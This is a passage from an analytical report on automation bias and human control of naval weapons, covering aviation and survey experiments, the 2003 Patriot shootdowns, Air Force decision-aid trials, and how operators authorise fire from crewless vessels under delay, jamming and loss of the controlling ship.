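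Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of error in 1999, again with students and a simulated flight. All the students had gauges, which the experimenters said were completely reliable, and some also had a computer that announced most of the events they had to respond to. Students with the computer partly relied on it instead of checking the gauges. When it failed to announce an event, they responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about two-thirds of the time.

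Professional pilots made similar mistakes in an earlier simulator study by Mosier and her colleagues. They shut down an engine after a false fire warning that the other instruments did not support, and some later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. The crew of the *Vincennes* similarly wrongly remembered a descending aircraft, although in their case the computer was correct.

In a 2004 paper on decision aids for urgent tasks, Cummings argued that time pressure worsens automation bias because people stop looking for contrary information once a computer has offered an answer. She advised against high levels of automation for command decisions in fast-changing conditions, where no aid can be perfectly reliable. Her reasoning applies to choosing a target, but much of the evidence came from aviation. A pilot who gets a doubtful warning can often keep flying while he investigates,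 but a tactical action officer with a missile approaching may not be able to wait, and she does not say what he should do instead.

### Taking over late

A person who takes over from a machine after only monitoring it starts with a poor picture of what is going on, and must rely on minimal information if they have to act quickly. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing before taking control. People who only monitor may also have lost the skill of manual control. Bainbridge thought the first generation of monitors were relying on what they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would have nothing comparable to draw on.

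Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in 1995 by giving people a navigation task with different amounts of computer help, then withdrawing it. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and understood the situation less well. Kahn and colleagues cite a fatal example, the loss of an Air France airliner. Inconsistent speed readings shut off the autopilot, and the crew stalled the aircraft while a computer voice repeatedly warned them of a stall. So many other alerts had arrived that the pilots could not tell what was happening.

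In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see how more automation generally affects operators. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely when a system went from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. This supports the case for automating identification before automating the decision to fire. Designers can't use these results to predict how many seconds a particular crew will lose, because the experiments used different tasks and many of the failures occurred more often than they would on a ship.

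Bainbridge drew a harsher conclusion for failures that unfold within seconds. A person cannot help in time, so the automatic response has to be reliable. If engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. A plant owner can follow that advice, but a navy facing sea-skimming missiles has less freedom because the enemy determines how quickly it must respond. It can still decide where to send the ship and when to leave the weapon in manual mode.

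### Why an accurate aid can be wrong about most hostile contacts

An identification aid's hostile labels, like the shots fired under the automatic rule described earlier, are less often right when few contacts are hostile. Suppose that an aid is right about 95% of hostile contacts and 95% of harmless ones, and that 1 contact in 100 is hostile. Out of 10,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the aid labels 95 of these correctly. It also labels 495 of the 9,900 harmless contacts as hostile. The share of its hostile labels that are right is therefore:

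95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The aid labels 95% of contacts correctly, but five out of six of its "hostile" labels are wrong. Only 5 of its 9,410 "harmless" labels are wrong. Operators see a harmless label about 16 times as often as a hostile one, so most of their experience is with the reliable label. The overall accuracy would not help them notice the difference, because a useless aid that labelled everything harmless would be right 99% of the time.

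The table applies the same aid to other kinds of traffic.

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Overall accuracy | Hostile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% |

Training can make the problem worse because exercises contain plenty of enemies. If half the contacts in a simulator are hostile, trainees may correctly learn that 19 out of 20 hostile labels are right. On patrol among airliners and fishing boats, only about 1 in 6 is right because far fewer contacts are hostile, yet the labels look the same on the screen.

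Crews can also make the opposite mistake and trust the aid too little. After a month of false alarms on patrol, operators may start to dismiss hostile labels, including a correct one. Which mistake they make depends on whether they find out what each contact really was. A test report could help by giving both the overall accuracy and the share of hostile labels that were right in the traffic the ship expects. Developers can also try to reduce the number of false hostile labels. If 1 contact in 100 is hostile, the aid would have to mislabel fewer than 1% of harmless contacts, instead of 5%, for a hostile label to be more likely right than wrong.

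### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Coalition aircraft were flying constantly and Iraq's hardly flew, so almost any aircraft the system misidentified would be friendly.

Hawley (2017) describes both cases in *Patriot Wars*. He is an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the study of its operators after the shootdowns. A person must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot worked lower,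 among ordinary air traffic, and its rules handled ambiguous tracks poorly. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war. It then assigned less experienced crews and shortened their training. According to Hawley, the remaining training was largely "rote drills", and instructors expected crews to trust the system without question. Crews passed by completing procedures and had little practice in deciding whether a track made sense.

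In the first shootdown, Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery engaged it in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second check before each shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby. A system in automatic mode could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

The second shootdown happened under this safeguard. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the units were in automatic mode, which he did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley explains that when the interceptor turned on its own seeker near the expected target, it found the F-18.

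An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias. He is persuasive about the second case, because the officer's order could have an ordinary or a lethal meaning, depending on a setting in another unit. But his claim that the shootdowns were predictable also vindicates him, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He admits that researchers in his field can predict the kind of error much better than when or how often it will happen.

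Kahn and colleagues report that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault in 2005 with Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. They write that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. If so, requiring approval for each shot would not have been enough to prevent those incidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software, and counts the Patriot cases among its examples. The explanations are compatible, since the software produced the false track and the training gave the crew little reason to question it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the primary risks of military AI lie in the technology itself, and points to over-reliance instead.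 Patriot supports this only in part, because better software would not have given the crew a false track to rely on.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask permission, so the restriction also largely took Patriot out of the fight. It was still in place when Hawley wrote. The Army later taught trainees how to query the system's identifications and added similar incidents to their exercises. But it did not make the training much longer, and crews still made the same sort of mistake in operational tests when events did not follow the script.

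The Navy organised the similar Aegis system differently. Kahn and colleagues describe a doctrine that relies more on human judgment, with several qualified sailors helping to identify each track and a 1991 manual warning them that the identification equipment may be faulty. The manual also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, crews "must assume that the contact is an enemy". This seems a poor rule for a ship surrounded by its own aircraft. The crews of the *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* made more of the decisions themselves and still shot at the wrong aircraft. The two services' accidents are too few, and their missions too different, to show which approach is safer.

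### An experiment in nine countries

Experiments can show what people would have decided without an automated aid, which accident investigators usually cannot determine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft with some or all of the distinguishing features hidden, and had either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

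Participants gave an answer and, in most rounds, then received a recommendation that the survey attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

They changed their answer 23% of the time. Among those with an AI aid, the rate was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This suggests that a navy should be careful about sending operators to sea with only a brief introduction to AI, though the differences are only a few percentage points. Few people had a strong background, so the estimate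 for that group is less certain.

Describing an AI as thoroughly tested had little effect, raising the rate at which people changed their answers by less than 2 percentage points. A harder task raised it by 3 or 4 points. People who had done better during practice changed their answers less often.

These results measure influence more than bias. The main outcome counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than chance, so they may have been sensible to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft, because there is no reason to expect the two groups to differ at this task. That is hard to accept when an operator has spent months learning it. The experiment is still useful for showing who takes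 an aid's advice, because it was large and used random assignment.

### Trials with military operators

The US Air Force has been testing AI decision aids with its operators since 2025, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first trial, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) claimed that machine support could help air battle managers make better decisions in much less time.

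In the second trial, seven teams of developers built tools to recommend which weapon to use against an identified target. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew reviewing them all would have had 0.6 seconds for each. Bainbridge anticipated this problem in 1983, arguing that if a computer decides faster and on more dimensions than a person can, the person cannot check that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

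The third trial, in September 2025, required whole plans of action and included Canadian and British operators. The Air Force said in Henley (2026), *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that the tools worked up to 90% faster than people and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. These viability figures compare the best tool with typical people. Breaking Defense (2026) reported more cautiously that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the humans. The exercise also accounted for bad weather only when an organiser announced its effects.

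Operators became more trusting as the trial went on. One lieutenant began as a sceptic and came to treat the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that she could build on, which is a sensible way to use them. The Air Force presented the growth in trust as a success, but more trust is an improvement only where the aid is reliable enough to justify it. Military researchers often present greater trust as a success too. Joseph Geeseman's report on a NATO survey, in the newsletter of the US Naval Aerospace Experimental Psychology Society, lists "enhancing trust in automation" as a research priority.

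The published results from these two trials do not include how often a crew accepted a bad recommendation, and the trials may have produced too few bad recommendations to measure this. If 97% of plans are viable, a trial with 20 problems will produce less than one bad plan on average. Testers would need to insert bad plans without telling the operators which ones they are, then count how many the operators approve. They would also need to count the good plans that operators reject, or a crew that rejected everything would appear to be the safest.

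The Air Force has continued the series. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teaming in a related experiment. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later DASH trial in which a Space Force officer led a crew that worked alongside Air Force battle managers. The trial's organisers collected workload data and said that a well-designed tool can free an operator's mind for other things. However, Onnasch and her colleagues found that lower workload tends to accompany worse performance when the automation fails.

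### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to show the operator the aid's confidence in its current advice. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested this on experienced pilots with an aid that diagnosed ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who could see how its confidence changed had fewer stalls and abandoned wrong advice sooner than pilots who knew only its average reliability. The method takes little of the operator's time but depends on an accurate confidence figure. An aid trained on exercises with many hostile contacts could show 95% confidence that a contact is hostile when the actual probability is 16%.

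In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), people who saw an AI's explanation for its answer were more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. A list of evidence for and against an identification, like the one on the Navy's experimental display of the 1990s, takes several seconds to read, but it seems a better design than a justification because it gives the officer specific points to question.

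A system can also make people think before they accept its answer, by delaying the answer or asking for their own judgment first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking got most of the benefit. In the earlier time budget, a ten-second delay would use more than a third of the 27 seconds available against the slower missile and would exceed the time available against the faster one. The same delay would be reasonable for a distant aircraft that might be friendly. Designers could vary the delay with the time remaining, but operators would then have to learn a system that behaves differently in an emergency.

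Hawley favours practice with failures as a remedy. He wants trainees to face "tough cases" until they know when to trust the system. In a 2008 laboratory study by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had seen a diagnostic aid make mistakes during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, although few checked everything they should have. Such training requires simulator time and instructors who can invent convincing failures. Bainbridge adds that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She warns against inserting artificial failures into the working system, because operators would stop trusting it.

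Adaptive automation shifts tasks between person and machine, usually according to workload. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, a ten-minute return to manual control made people better at catching the automation's later failures. Bainbridge had suggested a simpler approach, a short period of manual work in every shift. This would suit identification, which a crew can do by hand on a quiet day at little risk. Handing tasks back during an attack is more dangerous because each transfer can cause confusion over who is doing what, as happened with steering control aboard the *John S. McCain*.

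Reminders to pay attention are the cheapest remedy and probably the least effective. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 to add more prominent warnings for drivers who were not watching the road. Within months, the American safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered these warnings.

All of these measures add work. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A navy that wants its crews to check more should measure how long the checks take and include that time in the workload analysis, or the crews will drop the checks as soon as they are busy.

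### How far students and simulators stand in for a watch crew

Much of the evidence comes from students and members of the public who worked alone, for an hour or so, on a task they had just learned. Trained operators probably make the same kinds of error, though not necessarily as often. Professional pilots also followed false warnings in simulators, and the Patriot crews were trained soldiers in a real war. Adding a second person does not reliably prevent these errors. When Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals, the crews made about as many.

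The size of the effects at sea is much less certain, because experiments on students could overstate or understate it. Students have little at stake, so they may accept advice that an officer responsible for lives would question. They also see failures several times an hour, whereas a sailor may see none in a whole deployment and is probably slower to suspect one. Students in a laboratory also haven't had three weeks of broken sleep and don't have to contradict a captain.

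The best available substitute would be to test a ship's own watch team on its own consoles, late in a deployment, with a few wrong identifications placed among hundreds of correct ones. Crews already train on simulators that could run this test. The test would take time from other training, and some captains would dislike the results.

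## How operators fire weapons from crewless vessels

An operator who fires a weapon from a crewless vessel still follows the detect-to-engage sequence, but several platforms share its steps, and the operator may be hundreds of miles from all of them. Unlike a watch team on a warship, the operator can't send a lookout outside or ask a technician aboard the vessel why the radar looks wrong.

### From a distant sensor to a hit

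An American exercise off the Arabian Peninsula in October 2023 is the clearest public example of a remote engagement. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023) describes how crewed and crewless vessels worked together to identify a boat standing in for an enemy. Another crewless vessel, a speedboat called the Devil Ray, then fired small missiles at the boat and scored a direct hit each time. A human operator made the engagement decisions ashore, at the operations centre of Task Force 59, the US Navy unit that tests crewless vessels and AI in the region.

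The sensor that finds the target may be far from the weapon. In a Pacific exercise in April 2021, crewed and crewless systems together built the track for a missile that the destroyer *John Finn* fired, according to NAVSEA. The operator in such an engagement sees only a track or a camera picture. A camera with a 10-degree field of view covers one thirty-sixth of the horizon, so he will miss a fishing boat just beyond its edge until somebody turns the camera. He also knows less about the sensor's condition, because a crewless vessel has nobody aboard to notice salt on a lens or a loose antenna. Even on a crewed ship, a fault can go unnoticed, as it did when the crew of the *Gettysburg* did not know about one in their ship's identification equipment.

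The data then travel by radio or satellite to a crewed ship or a shore station. The operator sees where the target was at the last report, and the uncertainty grows while he decides. If the sensor loses sight of a boat, the boat could be anywhere in a circle around its last position:

radius = error in the last position + top speed × age of the report

Without the first term, the circle for a boat that can do 40 knots has a radius of 1.2 kilometres and an area of about 5 square kilometres after one minute. After five minutes, the radius is 6.2 kilometres and the area is 120 square kilometres. If these waters hold one fishing boat per 10 square kilometres, the smaller circle contains half a fishing boat on average and the larger one contains 12. A missile that searches for its own target could easily find the wrong boat in the larger circle. A display should therefore show the age of each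 report, and preferably the growing circle too.

The person who authorises the shot may be the tactical action officer of a nearby warship or an officer ashore. Either one sees the track, its identity and a message that the launcher is ready. The officer on the warship can check the track against his own ship's radar if the target is in range. An officer ashore usually has no second source, and neither officer can ask a sailor beside the launcher whether anything has drifted into the line of fire.

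After ordering a launch, the operator receives a status message when the missile has gone. If no message arrives, the missile may have failed to fire, or it may have fired and the link dropped the report. Repeating the order could then launch a second missile. Engineers can prevent this by numbering every order and programming the vessel to carry out each numbered order only once. A missile that fails to leave its launcher is harder to deal with, because no crew is aboard to make it safe and the next people to board will have to approach it.

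Somebody must also see what the missile hit. The target may be over the horizon from the launching vessel, so the view often comes from an aircraft, another vessel or a camera in the missile. Without it, the operator does not know whether to fire again, and the commander may never learn whether the missile hit the intended target.

### Who decided in the known cases

In September 2021 the Pentagon released a video of the crewless vessel *Ranger* launching an SM-6, a long-range missile for use against aircraft and ships. *Ranger* was a converted offshore supply vessel, and The War Zone reported that its containerised launcher held four missiles. According to Janes, the test probably took place in late 2020. In its announcement, reproduced in The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel* (2021), the Pentagon called the concept "game-changing" but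 did not mention a target or say who authorised the launch. The video is good evidence that a modest ship can carry and launch a large missile, but it does not show how a remote operator would choose a target.

During RIMPAC 2026, a multinational exercise near Hawaii, a sail-powered crewless vessel called a Surveyor fired two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles (JAGMs). According to its maker, Saildrone (2026), the vessel acted on target data for a stand-in for a fast boat, in coordination with the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group. It used the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System (ARES), which Saildrone describes as a "remotely operated combat system". That implies a person at a console, but neither Saildrone nor its partner Lockheed Martin (2026) says who authorised the shots, where that person was or whether the missiles hit anything.

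JAGM can home in on a laser spot or use its own radar, and the companies do not disclose which method they used. With laser guidance, somebody keeps a beam on the target during the missile's final approach and could still move the beam away. Radar guidance does not require this, so the operator has less chance to correct a mistake after launch.

Ukraine has gone further in combat by adapting heat-seeking air-to-air missiles for crewless boats and using them against aircraft (The Aviationist, 2026). Ukraine's military intelligence service says its Magura boats shot down a Russian helicopter over the Black Sea in December 2024 and two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. A heat-seeking missile suits a small boat because it needs no large radar and no guidance after launch. The operator steers by camera and satellite link and has to bring the aircraft into the seeker's view, so a person probably picked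 out each target. In its announcements, Ukraine did not explain who gave permission to fire or what the boats would have done if the link had failed.

On 12 July 2026, three explosive 24-foot Corsair boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. Schogol (2026), in *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes*, reported that the US military had been fielding the Corsair only since March. According to Sandboxx, the boat can steer itself, join a swarm or take orders from a person over a two-way link. The official account, CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), credits "CENTCOM forces" but does not specify who controlled the boats or which of these methods they used. A defence official told USNI News that CENTCOM ran the operation directly rather than through the Navy or Task Force 59.

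The target was a fixed installation, so a person almost certainly selected it before the boats set out. It is less clear whether anyone could have called them off after that. CENTCOM released pictures from a camera aboard one boat during its final approach. The boat must have transmitted them before it exploded, so its outgoing link still worked close to the pier. The pictures do not establish that the boat could also receive orders. They end at the explosions, so they do not show how much damage the boats did, although an aircraft overhead was also filming.

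American aircraft had already destroyed radars and air defence sites around the base. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) infers from the choice of a daylight boat attack that the waters had become fairly safe for US forces to operate in. If so, the strike was a weak test of remote control against an enemy who can fight back.

The latest case is a deployment that may involve no weapons. On 14 October 2026, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said that the *Theodore Roosevelt* group had sailed with a crewless vessel, and added, "Imagine having more guns out there." An unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) identified it as the 42-metre *Seahawk*, which the carrier's personnel had operated during RIMPAC. The newspaper dates the group's departure to late September, while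 The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October. *Seahawk* was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021, and the Navy has not released its present configuration. Before the deployment, Bradley Martin, a retired captain at the research organisation RAND, thought the Navy was probably not ready to fire weapons from *Seahawk*.

Officials and companies have called most of these events a "first". Their claims are compatible once each has its proper limits.

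| Event | What was new | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| Devil Ray, October 2023 | First lethal munitions fired from a crewless surface vessel in the Middle East, by the Navy's account | *Ranger* had launched an SM-6 elsewhere |
| Saildrone Surveyor, RIMPAC 2026 | First missile launch from a Saildrone | Other crewless vessels had fired missiles |
| Corsairs, July 2026 | First American use of sea drones in combat | Ukraine and the Houthis had attacked with explosive boats |
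| *Theodore Roosevelt* group, autumn 2026 | First carrier strike group to deploy with a crewless vessel too large to stow aboard a ship | Four crewless ships had deployed to the Western Pacific in 2023 |

### Delay and jamming

A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,800 kilometres up, and return. Video must travel to the operator and the operator's order must travel back, so the vessel can't respond to anything the operator sees for about half a second. Compressing and routing the video adds to the delay. Satellites in low orbit cut the signal's travel time to a few hundredths of a second.

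Sheridan and his colleague William Ferrell found in the 1960s that people controlling a machine that responds after a delay make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make another. This works for a mechanical arm, but a Corsair at its top speed of about 35 knots covers 18 metres every second, so designers have good reason to let such a boat steer itself while the operator chooses its destination. Delay also makes an order to stop firing less effective. If a crewless vessel carried a gun that fired 75 rounds a second, like the current Phalanx, a half-second delay would mean about 38 more rounds.

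A jammer transmits noise on the link's frequencies until the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so with similar antennas:

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ controller's power) × (controller's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If the controller is 50 kilometres from the vessel and an equally powerful jammer is 5 kilometres away, the vessel receives the jamming 100 times more strongly than its orders. Engineers can reduce the effect with antennas that are more sensitive in the controller's direction and signals that hop between frequencies, but the jammer is often closer than the controller because navies send crewless vessels to places too dangerous for people.

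Because jamming affects receivers, a jammer near the vessel can block the operator's orders while the vessel's pictures still reach him. He could then watch an engagement he cannot stop. A commander may also break contact deliberately by ordering the vessel not to transmit, since transmissions can reveal its position.

### What the vessel does without a link

The vessel's software must be able to detect a loss of contact. A controller can send a short signal at regular intervals, and the vessel starts its fallback behaviour when the signals have stopped for a set time. With a five-second limit, a wave that briefly blocks the antenna may trigger the fallback, but a limit of five minutes would let a 35-knot boat travel more than 5 kilometres with nobody in control.

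Somebody has to choose the fallback beforehand.

| Fallback | What the vessel does | Effect on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Keeps its weapons safe until contact returns | No shot without a current human decision |
| Return | Sails to a set point where contact is likely | Helps a person regain control, if the vessel's navigation still works |
| Continue on the last order | Completes the task already assigned | A person chose the target but can no longer change his mind |
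| Act under prior authority | Engages whatever meets conditions set in advance | A person chose the conditions, and software selects the target |

Having a vessel hold fire and return home when it loses contact with its operator preserves the most human control, but it is also the easiest response for an enemy to exploit. An enemy who knows about it can use a jammer to stop the vessel from firing and send it home. An enemy may also capture a vessel that cannot defend itself. Military Times reports that Iran claimed in September 2026 to have captured a malfunctioning American underwater vehicle, and that two Iranian boats later tried to take a Saildrone in the Strait of Hormuz before US forces destroyed the boats. Boarders who reached an armed vessel could capture its missiles.

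A boat carrying explosives needs another rule besides holding fire. A Corsair can carry up to 1,000 pounds of payload, and if that payload is explosive, a drifting Corsair endangers any ship that comes across it. Its designers have to decide whether it should disarm or sink itself after a certain time.

Letting a boat continue on its last order after it loses contact is easiest to justify when the target is fixed. At 35 knots a Corsair covers its last kilometre in under a minute, and if it lost contact at that point it would still reach the pier its planners had chosen. A civilian craft could come alongside the pier during that minute, but the risk is much smaller than it would be after an hour. The justification weakens quickly when the target is a moving ship, because the area the ship could have reached grows with the square of the time since contact was lost.

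A crewless vessel that acts under authority granted before it lost contact is following a rule similar to an Aegis doctrine statement, except that nobody can withdraw the rule while the vessel is out of contact. Giving the rule an expiry time and a geographic boundary therefore matters even more than it does aboard a cruiser. US policy limits this use of prior authority for semi-autonomous weapons.

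If a vessel fires unless an operator vetoes the shot, the operator cannot stop it when the communications link is broken. A navy that prefers this arrangement for its speed should have the vessel suspend automatic fire as soon as it loses the controller's signal. The navy might make a narrow exception for incoming missiles, which would also leave a warship's crew little time to decide.

### Delegated Autonomy Levels and the loss of the controlling ship

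Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, issued a framework called the Fighting Instructions in February 2026. According to Military Times, he said the Navy would use "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to define "what a unit manned or unmanned can do independently". The level depends partly on how well the unit can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and act without waiting for higher headquarters.

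Caudle's levels describe how much freedom a commander gives a unit, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's ten divide work between a person and a computer. Caudle's can therefore apply to a crewed destroyer as well as a crewless boat. A U.S. Navy document from January 2026 includes the idea in an "Enhanced Mission Command Framework", which matches a unit's delegated autonomy to "demonstrated situational competency". A unit would earn more freedom by showing that it can handle a given kind of situation, and could then keep fighting when communications are under attack.

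Putting crewed and crewless units on one scale hides a large difference in human control. When a commander lets a destroyer's captain fire without asking, a person still makes the decision, whereas software may make it if a crewless vessel is given the same freedom. Neither Caudle's definition nor the framework's specifies whether any level would allow a crewless vessel to choose a target while out of contact. Competence is also harder to demonstrate for software. A captain can apply some of the judgment gained in one crowded strait to the next, but an automated identification aid that does well in familiar traffic may do badly when the traffic changes.

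The levels also do not specify who gives the orders when the controlling ship is lost, a question raised in Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* In February, Caudle was not ready to release a strategy for unmanned systems because the Navy was still working out their command structure, according to Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*. In October he pointed out that Ukraine's methods would be much harder to use across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. At that distance there may be no second controller nearby.

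Command among warships can pass to the next officer in an agreed order. With a crewless vessel, the successor also needs the codes that make the vessel accept orders, a compatible console and trained operators. The successor must also know which targets the vessel has been assigned, which rules are active and how many missiles remain. All of this may be on the ship that has just been lost. *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026) includes a Navy photograph from April 2026 of a chief from a specialist crewless-vessel division aboard the carrier, at what the caption calls a standalone surveillance system. If the other ships in the group lack such specialists and equipment, they could not take over immediately.

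A carrier that goes silent may still be afloat. If a destroyer takes control of the crewless vessel and the carrier's radio then recovers, the two crews could send conflicting orders, or each could assume that the other had ordered the vessel to hold fire. The crew of the *John S. McCain* lost track of which console controlled the steering even though the two consoles were side by side. A crewless vessel should therefore accept weapon orders from only one controller at a time, indicate to both ships which one has control, and hold fire during the transfer.

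A House committee's draft defence bill would require the Navy to verify that it has worked out how to operate a crewless surface vessel before accepting one.

### Teaming with crewed ships or operating alone

For now the Navy is putting crewless vessels alongside crewed ships. Before the *Theodore Roosevelt* deployment, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commands the Pacific Fleet's surface force, described it as an experiment with such pairings, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy to experiment with tailored force pairing with Theodore Roosevelt deployment* (2026). Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute think tank, expected *Seahawk* to do much of a helicopter's reconnaissance work, but for longer and at greater range. In a small example at RIMPAC, the Surveyor's passive sensor and a Navy helicopter together identified a stand-in for an enemy radar.

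Teaming also helps the person who authorises force. With antennas at 20 metres and 5 metres, the heights used earlier for radar, a ship can reach the vessel by direct radio out to about 28 kilometres. Within that distance, the ship needs no satellite, may be able to check a target with its own radar, and can send help if someone tries to board the vessel. Martin expects the Navy to test whether the vessel should stay close or work over the horizon. A distant vessel gives earlier warning, but its operators need a satellite or relay aircraft to control it.

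Clark is also one of the main critics of teaming. *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* (Fabey, 2026) reports that he concluded from wargames Hudson ran for the Navy that teaming makes poor use of both crewed and crewless units. A submarine or stealth aircraft loses its concealment if an enemy can see its companion, but a companion with the same stealth and enough range is too complex and expensive to risk freely. Pairing *Seahawk* with a carrier is also difficult because it is slower than the carrier and may need fuel more often than the other ships, which would mean more visits from vulnerable tankers.

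Clark concedes that a medium-sized crewless vessel could bring extra missiles to a strike group. His argument is strongest for stealthy forces and for missions where a commander can accept losing the vessel. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the vessel's price. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses told Military Times that open-source estimates put a Corsair at about $1.1 million, and that many unmanned systems are cheaper than crewed ones but "not, per se, cheap".

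A wargame can compare how two forces might fare under its players' assumptions, but it is poor evidence of whether a remote operator would identify the right ship through a jammed link. A crewless force far from any crewed ship must rely on long-distance communications or on authority given in advance. Tallis sees surveillance as a good use for unmanned systems but does not yet see enough evidence that navies have meaningfully changed how they use crewless surface vessels for strikes.

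Navies should for now let crewless vessels work alone on surveillance and on strikes against fixed targets that people have already chosen. Armed vessels that hunt moving ships should stay within reach of a crewed ship, even if this limits their range and makes surprise harder. The crewed ship will improve control only if its operators have enough attention for each crewless vessel.

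## How many crewless vessels one operator can supervise

Navies hope that one operator will be able to supervise several crewless vessels. According to MarineLink's commentary on naval drones, *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats*, the rule for decades was many operators and many joysticks for each system. The number of vessels one operator can supervise depends on how often the vessels need help and how long each request takes.

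### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one operator can control at once, based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level, including understanding the problem, deciding what to do and giving the order.

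Suppose a vessel needs 1 minute of attention and can then run alone for 10. During those 10 minutes, the operator can give a minute each to ten other vessels before the first one needs him again, so he can handle 11:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11

This assumes that the vessels are identical, work independently and need help in perfect rotation. It also leaves the operator no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each vessel in the example takes about 9% of the operator's time, so a 70% limit would reduce the number from 11 to 7.

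Cummings and Mitchell add that vehicles often have to wait for help. A vehicle may queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may need help that he has not noticed. They put both delays in the denominator:

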